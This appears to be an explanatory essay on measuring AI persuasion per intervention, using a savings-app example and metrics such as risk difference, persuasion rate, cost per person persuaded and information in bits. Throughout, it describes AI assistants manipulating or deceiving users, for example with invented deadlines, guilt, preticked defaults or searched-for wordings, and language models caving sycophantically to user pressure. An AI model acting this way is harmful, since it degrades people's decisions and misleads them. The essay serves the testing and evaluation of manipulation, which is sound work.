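# Measuring how few interventions an AI model needs to shift a human decision

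## What counts as an intervention and as a changed decision

An AI system can influence a person's decision by arguing at length, making a single suggestion, or changing how the options look on a screen. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have measured all of these, though mostly in separate experiments and in different units. Comparing them requires measuring how far a decision shifts for each change in what the person sees or is told. This matters for safety because AI developers have begun to test their models for manipulation, and a single small change gives testers little evidence to examine.

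For example, a saver has £1,000 to invest for five years and is choosing between two funds in an app that includes an AI assistant. One fund holds 500 of the world's largest companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other holds young technology companies and might gain or lose 25%. The two funds come from an experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The app's operator wants the saver to choose the technology fund.

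The app could open with the technology fund already ticked, so that a saver who just presses "continue" buys it. It could leave the boxes empty and replace the sentence "in a bad year you might lose £250" with "even in a bad year you might keep £750", which gives the same fact. The assistant could advise in one line that the technology fund is the better pick over five years. Or it could discuss the choice over ten messages, with past returns, company histories and answers to the saver's worries.

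An intervention is a single deliberate change to what the saver sees or is told. The ticked box, the new sentence and the line of advice each count as one intervention, and the conversation counts as ten. The target option is the choice the influence pushes towards, in this case the technology fund. The footprint of a push is the number and size of the interventions one person receives. It includes size because a one-line tip and a 300-word essay are each a single message.

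### The unit of counting

How many interventions an AI appears to make depends a good deal on what one counts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for policy positions in text chats. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, and a conversation of about six exchanges contained about 37 fact-checkable claims, or roughly six per reply. A version restricted to human length and speed had almost the same number of exchanges (6.4 against 6.5) but made only about 12 claims. The two versions made nearly the same number of interventions if each message counts as one, but the unrestricted version made about three times as many if each claim does. The unrestricted version also moved attitudes 4.2 points further on a 100-point scale.

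The number of claims per message varies between experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 12,681 claims in 6,324 chatbot messages, or about two per message, while *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.70. The number also varies with the instructions given to the model. In the 2025 study, one version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten under other instructions. So "one message" doesn't specify how many claims a person receives, and a single long message could contain twenty.

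Counting claims does not work for a ticked box, which contains none. Defaults are also hard to count because a developer changes the default once and the change then affects everyone who opens the app. If a million savers open it, the change could count as one intervention or as a million, one for each saver. The per-person count is the right one for comparing a default with a conversation, since it describes what each saver encountered. An auditor who wants to find the source of the influence may care more about the developer's count. A conversation can also count as a single intervention on that measure, because one hidden instruction to the assistant can tilt every chat it has. There is no natural way to equate a tick with 300 words, so comparisons of footprint are more reliable within one kind of intervention than across kinds.

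### Attitude, stated choice and action

"The saver's decision changed" can mean that the saver now thinks better of the technology fund (a changed attitude), says that most of the £1,000 should go there (a changed stated choice), or moves the money (a changed action).

How much an AI changes people's opinions can be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails and pressed the button. Answering yes to "do you wish to sign?" was not enough. By this measure, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI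 that most improved people's opinion of the petition were not the ones that most increased signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

Eight or fifteen data points cannot rule out a moderate link, but the detailed results also suggest the link is weak. In the second study, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A saver who has long liked the technology fund but never got round to buying it is like those existing supporters. A ticked box might be enough to get them to buy it, and a questionnaire about attitudes would show no change.

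The unit of the outcome needs the same care. Persuasion experiments often report "percentage points" that are average shifts on a 0–100 agreement scale. A ten-point average shift could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, and it doesn't show how many would now choose differently. In a fundraising trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI beat professional canvassers by 14.7 points on the average share of a £1 bonus given to charity, or about 15 pence per person, but by 6.0 points on the share of people who gave anything.

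When the same researchers followed up with participants in the attitude experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Unlike an attitude, which can drift back by itself, a completed purchase generally stands until somebody reverses it.

### Comparison with a control group

Suppose 65 of 100 savers who first preferred the steady fund switch to the technology fund after a chat with the assistant. We can't credit the assistant with all 65 switches, because people also change their minds when they reconsider a question or read something in the meantime. In the fund experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, 153 of 435 people switched sides after reading a few static cards, with no AI involved.

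Comparing savers who opened the chat with savers who ignored it would not help much either, because those who seek advice may already be readier to change. Random assignment solves this problem. The experimenter in effect tosses a coin for each saver to decide who receives the intervention and who goes into the control group. The two groups then differ only by the intervention and by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

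Even so, nobody can observe the same saver both with and without the ticked box. An experiment therefore measures only the net change across the group and cannot identify whose choices changed. An intervention that wins over fifteen people and puts off five gives the same result as one that wins over ten and puts off none.

The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group receives. In the two 2026 studies led by Hackenburg, the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, so the effect is the difference between persuasion and no persuasion. In the fund experiment, the control group received cards that already leaned towards one fund, so the effect is what an AI adds to material that is already one-sided. An effect measured the second way will usually be smaller for the same AI.

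The risk difference is the share of people who choose the target option with the intervention minus the share who choose it in a control group without the intervention. Suppose 20 of 100 savers choose the technology fund from an empty form and 30 of 100 choose it when its box starts ticked. The risk difference is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the default may have had no effect. With 1,000 savers in each group and the same shares, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points.

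The odds of choosing an option are the number of people who choose it divided by the number who do not. The odds are 30/70 = 0.43 with the tick and 20/80 = 0.25 without it, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio is a poor guide to how many decisions changed, because its size depends on how common the choice was to begin with.

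| Case | Without | With | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: a common choice | 45% | 55% | 10 points | 1.49 |
| Invented: a rare choice | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.35 |
| Akbulut and colleagues: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 3.44 |
| Akbulut and colleagues: staked a bonus on their strategy | 52% | 62% | 10 points | 1.52 |

The rare choice and the switch of funds have nearly the same odds ratio, but the switch of funds involves three times as many changed decisions per hundred people. People were about 1.9 times as likely to switch (65% against 35%), not 3.44 times, which is the odds ratio. In both real cases, "without" means the cards and "with" means an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics. Dividing a risk difference by the footprint gives the influence per intervention.

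### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and deception

Two interventions can change the decisions of the same number of savers by different means. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in principle resist, which distinguishes it from coercion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. An assistant persuades rationally if it describes the funds' real record, and deceives if it invents a midnight deadline. If it plays on the saver's guilt about a neglected pension, it may be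 manipulating them even if it says nothing false.

Akbulut and colleagues keep this scheme but exclude nudging, which they treat as related to manipulation but distinct from it. A nudge changes how the options are presented without changing the options or their prices. The ticked box and the £750 sentence are both nudges in this sense.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many real exchanges mix the two. A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client in the same session. The £750 sentence is also hard to classify. If it works, it does so because people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, a tendency that El-Sayed and colleagues give as an example of a heuristic. Whether the sentence manipulates then depends on whether it makes the saver's decision worse, which is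 hard to establish for one short sentence. The narrower wording in Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, would settle the question quickly. It contrasts giving people reasons they can inspect and reject with manipulating them, which bypasses that process through deception. A ticked box asserts nothing, so it could hardly be manipulation under that wording.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) shows that philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That would cover a default whose purpose the saver never suspects, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people notice and still call manipulative. Other philosophers see manipulation as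 trickery that leads someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. The £750 sentence might qualify, but nagging does not. Accounts based on pressure would cover nagging, including an assistant that will not drop the subject for ten messages, but a box that the saver can untick exerts hardly any pressure. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

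People also disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders argue that a form must have some layout and a surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so choosing the arrangement on purpose cannot be manipulative. The usual reply is that some jostling is inevitable on a crowded train, but that doesn't entitle a passenger to push a rival out of the door on purpose. This reply seems right to me, but it shows only that a nudge isn't excused by being inevitable, and it doesn't settle which nudges need excusing.

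Whether manipulation requires intent, and how much harm matters, are also in dispute. Software that tries out many screens and keeps whichever sells most of the technology fund may have no intention in the ordinary sense. It can still be manipulative on Michael Klenk's account, which requires only a disregard for whether the method shows people reasons for what they do. Akbulut and colleagues hold that the process of manipulation always does some harm, whatever its result. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Most philosophers would say that harm is not all that makes manipulation wrong, since a default that tricks a saver into the better fund can still be objectionable.

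One view is that an AI system must give people many claims to influence them, and that a few claims have only a small effect. Another is that a single suggestion is enough if it reaches the person as they are choosing. Others think the number of interventions is the wrong thing to focus on, because influence is objectionable for how it works or the harm it does.

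## Measures of influence per intervention

Researchers have no standard measure of how much an AI system influences people, either overall or per intervention, so each group reports its own figures. Akbulut and colleagues record whether a participant's belief flips or grows stronger, whether the participant agrees in principle to act, and whether they commit money. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on recent models, gives a mean "opinion shift value" and a "successful persuasion rate". These two measures can rank models differently. Qwen3-Max produced a smaller mean shift than Doubao-Seed-1.8 (3.25 against 3.64) but succeeded more often (95.5% against 82.2%). All of these figures measure the effect of a whole conversation, so they can't show whether the first message produced most of it.

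Medicine, economics and computer science have measures that could be used for influence per intervention, and they are easiest to compare on the same data. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns savers to receive 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 messages from an investment app's assistant, all in favour of the same technology fund. Everyone chooses a fund after the same length of time. The numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the groups are large enough for chance differences to be ignored.

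| Messages | Chose the target option | Risk difference | Points added per extra message | People per changed choice | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 52% | 12 points | 12 | 8.3 | 20% |
| 2 | 56% | 16 points | 4 | 6.3 | 27% |
| 4 | 58% | 18 points | 1 | 5.6 | 30% |
| 8 | 59% | 19 points | 0.25 | 5.3 | 32% |

### Effects and numbers of messages

Write p(k) for the share who choose the target option after k messages. The effect at a fixed budget is then

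p(k) − p(0)

which is the risk difference from an ordinary randomised trial. Most persuasion experiments report something of this kind. In a comparison with professional canvassers by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, the budget was a conversation with a median of 5 turns and 10 minutes.

Testing at a fixed budget measures only one point on the dose-response curve. An experimenter who tested only eight messages would find an effect of 19 points, or 2.4 points per message, but would not know that a single message has an effect of 12 points. Another assistant might gain 2 points with one message, 5 with two, 10 with four and 19 with eight. The two assistants would have the same effect with eight messages, although the first is six times as effective with one.

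The marginal effect of one more message avoids this problem. Going from j messages to k, it is

(p(k) − p(j)) / (k − j)

In the invented experiment, the first message adds 12 points and the second adds 4. The third and fourth add 1 point each on average, and the next four add a quarter of a point each. Field experiments on advertising sometimes estimate this effect of additional messages. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of such work, describes a clothing retailer that sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. The extra five raised the number of purchases by 5% among frequent buyers and by 14% among infrequent ones. The trial can't measure the effect of the first catalogue, because both groups received at least 12.

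Marginal effects also depend on the order of the messages. If the assistant always opens with its best argument, the curve will flatten partly because the later arguments are weaker and partly because savers have heard enough. Shuffling the order separates these explanations, but it makes the opening message weaker on average.

A more direct answer to "how few are enough?" is the smallest number of messages whose effect reaches a set threshold T:

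k* = the smallest k for which p(k) − p(0) ≥ T

k* is the smallest number of messages whose effect reaches a chosen threshold, much like the minimum effective dose in drug research. One message gives an effect of 12 points and two give 16, so k* is one for a threshold of 10 points and two for a threshold of 15. For a threshold of 17, the smallest tested number that works is four, although three might have been enough. No tested number reaches 20 points. k* therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold, and with a threshold of 15, an effect of 14.9 points counts as a failure.

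A message's influence also depends on its wording. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models give way when a user disputes their answer. Adding a sentence that named the user's preferred answer raised the share of replies matching that answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. People may be less sensitive than small language models to a change like this. Still, k* is specific to the set of messages used as well as to the people who read them.

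People per changed choice is one divided by the risk difference. Doctors know it as the number needed to treat. One message gives 1/0.12, or 8.3 people, and eight messages give 5.3. Multiplying by the number of messages brings the footprint back in:

messages per changed choice = k / (p(k) − p(0))

This comes to 8.3 messages with a budget of one, 12.5 with two, 22 with four and 42 with eight. An operator with a fixed number of messages and plenty of savers would do best to send one message per saver.

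Both ratios become unstable when the effect is small. A risk difference of 10 points with a confidence interval from −2 to 22 gives 10 people per changed choice. The interval for that number starts at 4.5 people, runs up to infinity (no effect) and continues into negative numbers, where the message drives people away. It is safer to calculate the interval for the risk difference and convert only the final estimate.

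### The persuasion rate

A message can't win over people who would have chosen the target option anyway. Nor can it win over people who never see it. The persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of the television channel Fox News, adjusts for both. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use it to compare studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

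Here y_T and y_C are the shares who take the action in the treatment and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y₀ is the share who would act without any message. Researchers often can't observe y₀ and use y_C in its place. In the invented experiment, everyone in the one-message group receives the message and no one in the control group does, so the rate is 12 points divided by the 60% who would not act without a message, or 20%.

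The adjustment can be very large. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by 1 percentage point, which is the risk difference. But only 10% of the treatment group received a letter, and 80% were going to vote anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, meaning that the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

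Some of the real interventions in the survey were small. In a study from the 1920s, a single card reminding people to register to vote was associated with a rise in registration from 33% to 42%. That is a persuasion rate of 13.4%, and one changed choice for every 11 people. In a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door visits had a persuasion rate of 15.6%, and one to three mailed cards had a rate of 1.0%. In the catalogue trial, which group seemed more influenced depended on the measure. Infrequent buyers had the larger percentage rise in purchases, but frequent buyers had the higher persuasion rate (7.0% against 4.3%), because the rate counts customers who bought at least one item, regardless of how many.

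Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, point out that the formula need not give the persuasion rate of any actual group of people. The persuasion rate should be the probability that a person acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it. The formula divides the effect on the people reached by the share of the whole population left to persuade, but the people reached can be very different from the population as a whole. Suppose that 60% of savers would buy the technology fund anyway, that the assistant reaches 10% of savers, and that purchases rise by 5 percentage points. Half of the savers reached have changed their choice. Dividing that half by the 40% of all savers left to persuade gives a persuasion rate of 125%, which is impossible. The savers reached must have been less likely than average to buy the fund anyway. According to the paper's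 published abstract, the common measure often overstates the true rate.

The problem disappears when everyone in the treatment group receives the message and no one in the control group does. Researchers can usually arrange this in an experiment inside an app, so the persuasion rate is more trustworthy there than in most of the field studies for which economists devised it.

### Cost per person persuaded

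A political campaign cares less about the number of messages than about the bill. The measure for this purpose is

cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person / risk difference

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos. In its first experiment, with 5,198 people, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. The median conversation contained five chatbot messages totalling 258 words. The paper then estimated the cost of producing the lasting 5-point effect.

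Most of the cost of persuading people with chatbots came from recruiting them. The researchers spent $199.74 on social media advertisements and got 55 conversations. Adding about 5 cents per conversation for running the model gives $3.68 each, and dividing by the effect of 5 percentage points (0.05) gives $74 per person persuaded. Offering participants a dollar lowered this to $53, and recruiting through a survey platform to $48. For video advertisements, the researchers assumed a price of 5 cents a view ($50 per thousand) and a real-world effect only 1% as large as in the experiment, where people had to watch carefully. That gives an effect of 0.05 percentage points and a cost of $100 per person persuaded. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports almost the same figures for the version since published in a journal, with $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for video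 advertisements.

The comparison depends heavily on the 1% figure. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of the effect would survive outside the experiment, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would put the advertisements at about $7 per person persuaded, far below the chatbots. The researchers didn't discount the chatbots' effect in the same way, and they acknowledge that this may make chatbots look better than they are. If only 14% of that effect survived, the chatbots' cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per person persuaded. The finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on treating the two methods differently, and it shouldn't carry much weight.

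Cost is also a poor guide to influence per intervention. Only 5 cents of the $3.68 paid for the persuading, and the rest paid for people's attention. No one has to pay for that attention when people already use an assistant. If a conversation with it had the same 5-point effect, the cost would be about $1 per person persuaded, with no change in what the assistant said or how well it worked.

### The smallest change that alters an answer

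Computer scientists who attack image classifiers ask a question very close to that of the fewest messages. They start with an image that the classifier labels correctly and look for the smallest alteration that makes the label wrong. If x is the image as a list of numbers and r is the alteration, the problem is to

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews dozens of methods for doing this. Researchers measure the size of the alteration, written ‖r‖, with one of several norms. The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change.

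| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Two pixels change, by 3 and by 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 pixels change by 1 each | 25 | 5 | 1 |

All three alterations are the same size by L2, but the first is the smallest by L0 and the largest by L-infinity. Real attacks differ in which measure they keep small. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, possibly by a lot. The fast gradient sign method works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel in that direction by the same tiny amount.

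For text, L0 would be the number of words changed, or the number of messages if the message is the unit, which corresponds to the "number" half of a footprint. L-infinity would be the size of the most drastic single edit, and L2 would combine number and size. But words have no natural size. Each word can be represented as a list of numbers and the distances between lists measured, but a short distance need not mean a small change for the reader. Inserting "not" into "you should sell" reverses the advice with one word, while replacing fifty words in a paragraph with synonyms may not change the reader's view at all. L0 at least has a clear meaning for text, whereas the other two norms depend on how words are represented, and researchers would choose different representations.

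An attack also gives only an upper bound on the smallest change needed. If a classifier separates two labels by a straight line, a simple formula gives the exact distance to that line. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool, one of the methods in the review, approximates it by a straight line, moves towards that line, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool found alterations five to ten times smaller than those of the older fast gradient sign method, which had therefore made the classifiers look much more robust than they were. Likewise, a finding that savers need two messages for a 15-point effect means that they need at most two, because a better message might produce the same effect alone.

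Wiyatno and colleagues also mention evidence that some of these altered images mislead people who see them only briefly. But a norm measures the change to the input, not its effect on a population, so studies of people still need to report a risk difference as well.

### Influence in bits

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, propose a common unit for very different interventions. They study changes to how choices appear that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for humans, and they call these mecha-nudges. Their measure asks how much easier it becomes to predict the agent's decision after seeing the text in front of it:

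usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the decision and X is the text. A predictor's surprise at a decision, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that decision. H(Y) is the lowest average surprise that a given type of predictor can achieve without the text, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with the text. Suppose an agent buys half of all products, so a predictor without the text gives buying and not buying a 50% probability each. If a product's listing raises the predicted probability of the actual decision to 80%, the listing carries log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, of information about the decision. If the listing misleads the predictor and lowers that probability to 20%, it carries −1.32 bits.

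Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About one million were from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and five million were from after it. They had the language model GPT-5-mini select or pass over each listing, and balanced the sample so the two decisions were equally common. They then trained a smaller model to predict the decisions with and without the listing's text, separately for each period.

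The older listings carried 0.645 bits out of a possible 1. The newer ones carried 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the 0.355 bits that remained. Controlling for price, reviews and similar features reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. Having an AI rewrite old listings without changing the facts added only 0.018 bits, so AI polishing does not seem to explain the result. Official drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no detectable change over the same years.

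Frey and Ethayarajh found little or no change for people. Participants looked at listings from both periods, made their own choices, and estimated how likely another person who saw the same listing would be to guess those choices. The change from older to newer listings was −0.015 bits, with a confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. The study is evidence about influence on AI agents, with hardly any sign of an effect on human buyers. It also did not randomise the listings, and Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that ChatGPT caused the increase for AI agents or that sellers intended it.

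Measuring influence in bits is attractive because a ticked box, a sentence and a photograph could all be scored on one scale, but the score doesn't show which way a decision moved. The words that made the agent's decision more predictable included "scarce", which highlights rarity, and "junk", which makes rejection easier to foresee. In the invented experiment, where half of the savers receive one message and half receive none, knowing a saver's group gives about 0.01 bits of information about their choice. A message that cut purchases from 52% to 40% would give exactly the same amount. A tester who wants to know whether an assistant is pushing people towards a particular fund therefore also needs the risk difference, because its sign shows the direction of the effect.

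The two figures share a unit but were also measured differently. The machine figure came from training a predictor, while the human figure came from people's own estimates of how predictable they were, so the exact gap between 0.143 and −0.015 may not mean much.

### Hidden thresholds and hidden losses

Readers can infer how many messages each person needs from the invented table only if no message ever puts anybody off. Under that assumption, out of every 100 savers, 40 need none, 12 need one, 4 need two, 2 need three or four, 1 needs between five and eight, and 41 need more than eight or will never switch.

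An individual saver's threshold for changing a decision stays hidden because the saver can't unread the first message. A program can attack the same classifier a thousand times, starting afresh each time, and researchers can test language models in a similar way. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) put each of 240 moral questions to a model 21 times to see how evenly its answers split, then tested how often it changed its answer when a user disagreed. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 25.5 percentage points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its own answers had been most divided. For a group of people, the average effect will depend on how many were undecided to begin with.

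The average is also a net figure, which affects the persuasion rate. If the first message won over 12 savers in every 100 and lost none, the rate is 12/60, or 20%. If it won over 20 and lost 8 who found it pushy, the rate is 20/60, or 33%. The usual formula gives 20% in both cases because it uses the net gain of 12. Jun and Lee explicitly state the assumption it requires, that everybody who would act without the message would also act with it.

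Without that assumption the formula gives only a lower bound, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) also explains. The upper bound can be much higher. In the most extreme case that fits the invented data, the message persuades 52 of the 60 savers who would otherwise have refused and dissuades all 40 who would have agreed. The persuasion rate would then be 87%. The two percentages alone do not rule this out, although it is implausible for a friendly message about an investment fund.

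Asking savers beforehand which fund they prefer narrows the range. If the message lowers purchases of the technology fund among savers who already preferred it, compared with similar savers in the control group, it is driving some people away. This matters for safety because driving some savers away doesn't undo the harm to those it misleads. An assistant that pushes equal numbers of savers in opposite directions has a risk difference of zero, even though it may have made many decisions worse.

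### Stopping at the first yes

An experimenter might look for each person's threshold by sending one message at a time, asking for a decision after each, and stopping as soon as the person agrees. This procedure counts every chance reversal as a success, although it looks efficient.

Suppose the messages do nothing at all, but a saver who leans towards the steady fund has a 10% chance of answering "technology fund" whenever the assistant asks, simply because they are unsure. The share who have said it at least once after n requests is

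1 − 0.9ⁿ

The share of people counted as persuaded would be 10% after one request, 41% after five and 57% after eight. The experimenter would report that eight messages persuaded most people, even though only 10% would choose the technology fund at any given moment. This calculation treats each answer as independent. A few waverers probably account for most of the reversals, which would lower the 57%, but the bias always overstates persuasion.

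The same problem affects a measure used on language models. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested whether 17 models would abandon a position under five rounds of pressure from a user. In their debate setting, the user repeats the same disagreement each round. They define "turn of flip" as the average first turn at which the model departs from its expected position, and "number of flips" as how often it changes sides. Turn of flip scores in the debates ranged from 0.83 to 4.97. If the score counts the turns a model holds out, up to a maximum of five, a model that ignored the user but reversed at random on 10% of turns would average 3.7 and so appear fairly easy to sway.

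How often models reverse at random varies a lot. For turn of flip, the relevant comparison would be a conversation of the same length without the pressure. Huang and Zhang built such a control by replaying each exchange with only the user's objection deleted. They then subtracted the rate at which answers still changed, which reached 26% in some conditions for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a control run in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 500 mathematics questions nine times without pushback, and its accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. But accuracy is also a net figure, so it stays level if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

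Turn of flip also needs a rule for conversations in which the model never gives way. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, apply it to AI agents that can claim a reward early or hold out for up to 20 steps. They plot the share still holding out after each step and estimate the hazard, which is the chance that an agent still holding out gives in at a given step. In the savers example, the hazard would be a flat 10%, the same as in the control group, and the messages have an effect only where the two hazards differ.

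*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, points out that the user in these debates never offers a good reason to change, so the test can't separate a model that rightly resists empty pressure from one that would refuse to listen to anything. The objection also applies to tests of people, since a saver who changes funds for a good reason, such as learning about a hidden fee, still counts as flipping at turn one. For people, the simplest way to avoid the stopping problem is to fix the number of messages in advance and record each person's decision once, at the end, as in the invented experiment.

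### The search behind a short message

A single message may be the product of a great deal of work. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, models a persuader who has a collection of true facts and may reveal any selection of them. The listener updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The question is whether some selection R of the facts raises the listener's belief in a claim E to a given threshold:

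P(E | R) ≥ τ

The problem is hard because facts interact. "The technology fund fell 20% last year" lowers a saver's opinion of the fund, but the same fact followed by "every similar fund fell 40%" may raise it. So the persuader can't score the facts one at a time and keep the good ones. Checking one selection is quick, but 20 facts allow about a million selections and 30 allow about a billion.

Wojtowicz argued that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve a large family of difficult problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, showed that the original proof was flawed because it relied on cases in which the listener must become completely certain. Those cases are easy, because if any selection of true facts makes the listener certain, revealing every true fact does so too.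 Grastien then gave a new proof that the general problem, with thresholds below certainty, is NP-hard.

The theorem is a worst-case result. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy, for example when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader reports only the high ones. Real listeners also don't follow the rules of probability exactly. The theorem concerns finding any selection of facts that works, but finding the shortest is at least as hard, because a persuader who could always find the shortest would also know whether any working selection exists.

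Two assistants can have the same footprint after very different amounts of effort. One might send the saver a sentence chosen from a million candidates, while another sends the first sentence it generates. Both have a footprint of one. The footprint is enough for studying what the saver experienced. To study how easily an AI system could do this again, with a different saver and a different choice, researchers should also record how many candidates it tried and what feedback it had on them.

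Searching for the best wording also distorts the measured effect. Suppose 20 wordings all have no effect, and an experimenter tests each against its own control group at the usual 5% significance level. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect towards the target option. The best-scoring of many wordings will nearly always look more effective than it is. Testing it again on new people corrects for this.

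### How many people an experiment needs

All of these measures, apart from the perturbation norms, rest on differences between groups, and small differences take a lot of people to detect. If p is the typical share choosing the target option and d is the difference to detect, each group needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

The variance of one saver's yes-or-no choice is p(1 − p), and comparing two groups doubles it. The usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, contribute a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.8. Doubling that for the two groups gives the 16, after rounding.

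When half of people choose the target option, an experiment needs 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points and 40,000 to detect 1 point. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Rarer choices require fewer people. If only 5% choose the target option, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 7,600 per group. Asking people about their views beforehand also reduces the number, by half if their answers account for half of the variation in their choices.

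In the invented experiment, the experimenter would need fewer than 300 savers per group to detect the first message's 12-point effect. Detecting the one-point difference between four messages and eight would take about 39,000 per group, and detecting the quarter of a point that one of those later messages adds would take more than 600,000. Experiments of ordinary size can therefore show that a first message works, but not whether the dose-response curve has flattened or is still rising slowly.

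Finding the smallest number of messages that reaches a threshold also requires a large sample. Two messages have a true effect of 16 points, just over the threshold of 15. A sample of 500 savers per group is more than enough to show that two messages have some effect. But the measured effect would fall below 15 points more than a third of the time, and the experimenter would then conclude that savers need four messages. Establishing that the effect exceeds 15 points means detecting a 1-point difference, which again takes nearly 40,000 people per group.

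## The view that persuasion depends on how much is said

On one view, an AI changes people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information, and any single remark does little. The assistant in the savings app would then need something like its ten-message conversation to sway many savers, because its one-line tip would sway few. If this is right, testers are in a fairly good position, because an AI would have to produce a lot of text to influence people greatly, and testers can read that text.

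The best evidence for this view comes from two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the first set, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults in 2024 and 2025. Each person in the main groups discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for a particular position. People rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effects below are average shifts on that scale compared with a control group, so they can't be converted into the number of people a model must talk to for each choice it changes.

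### A conversation against a single message

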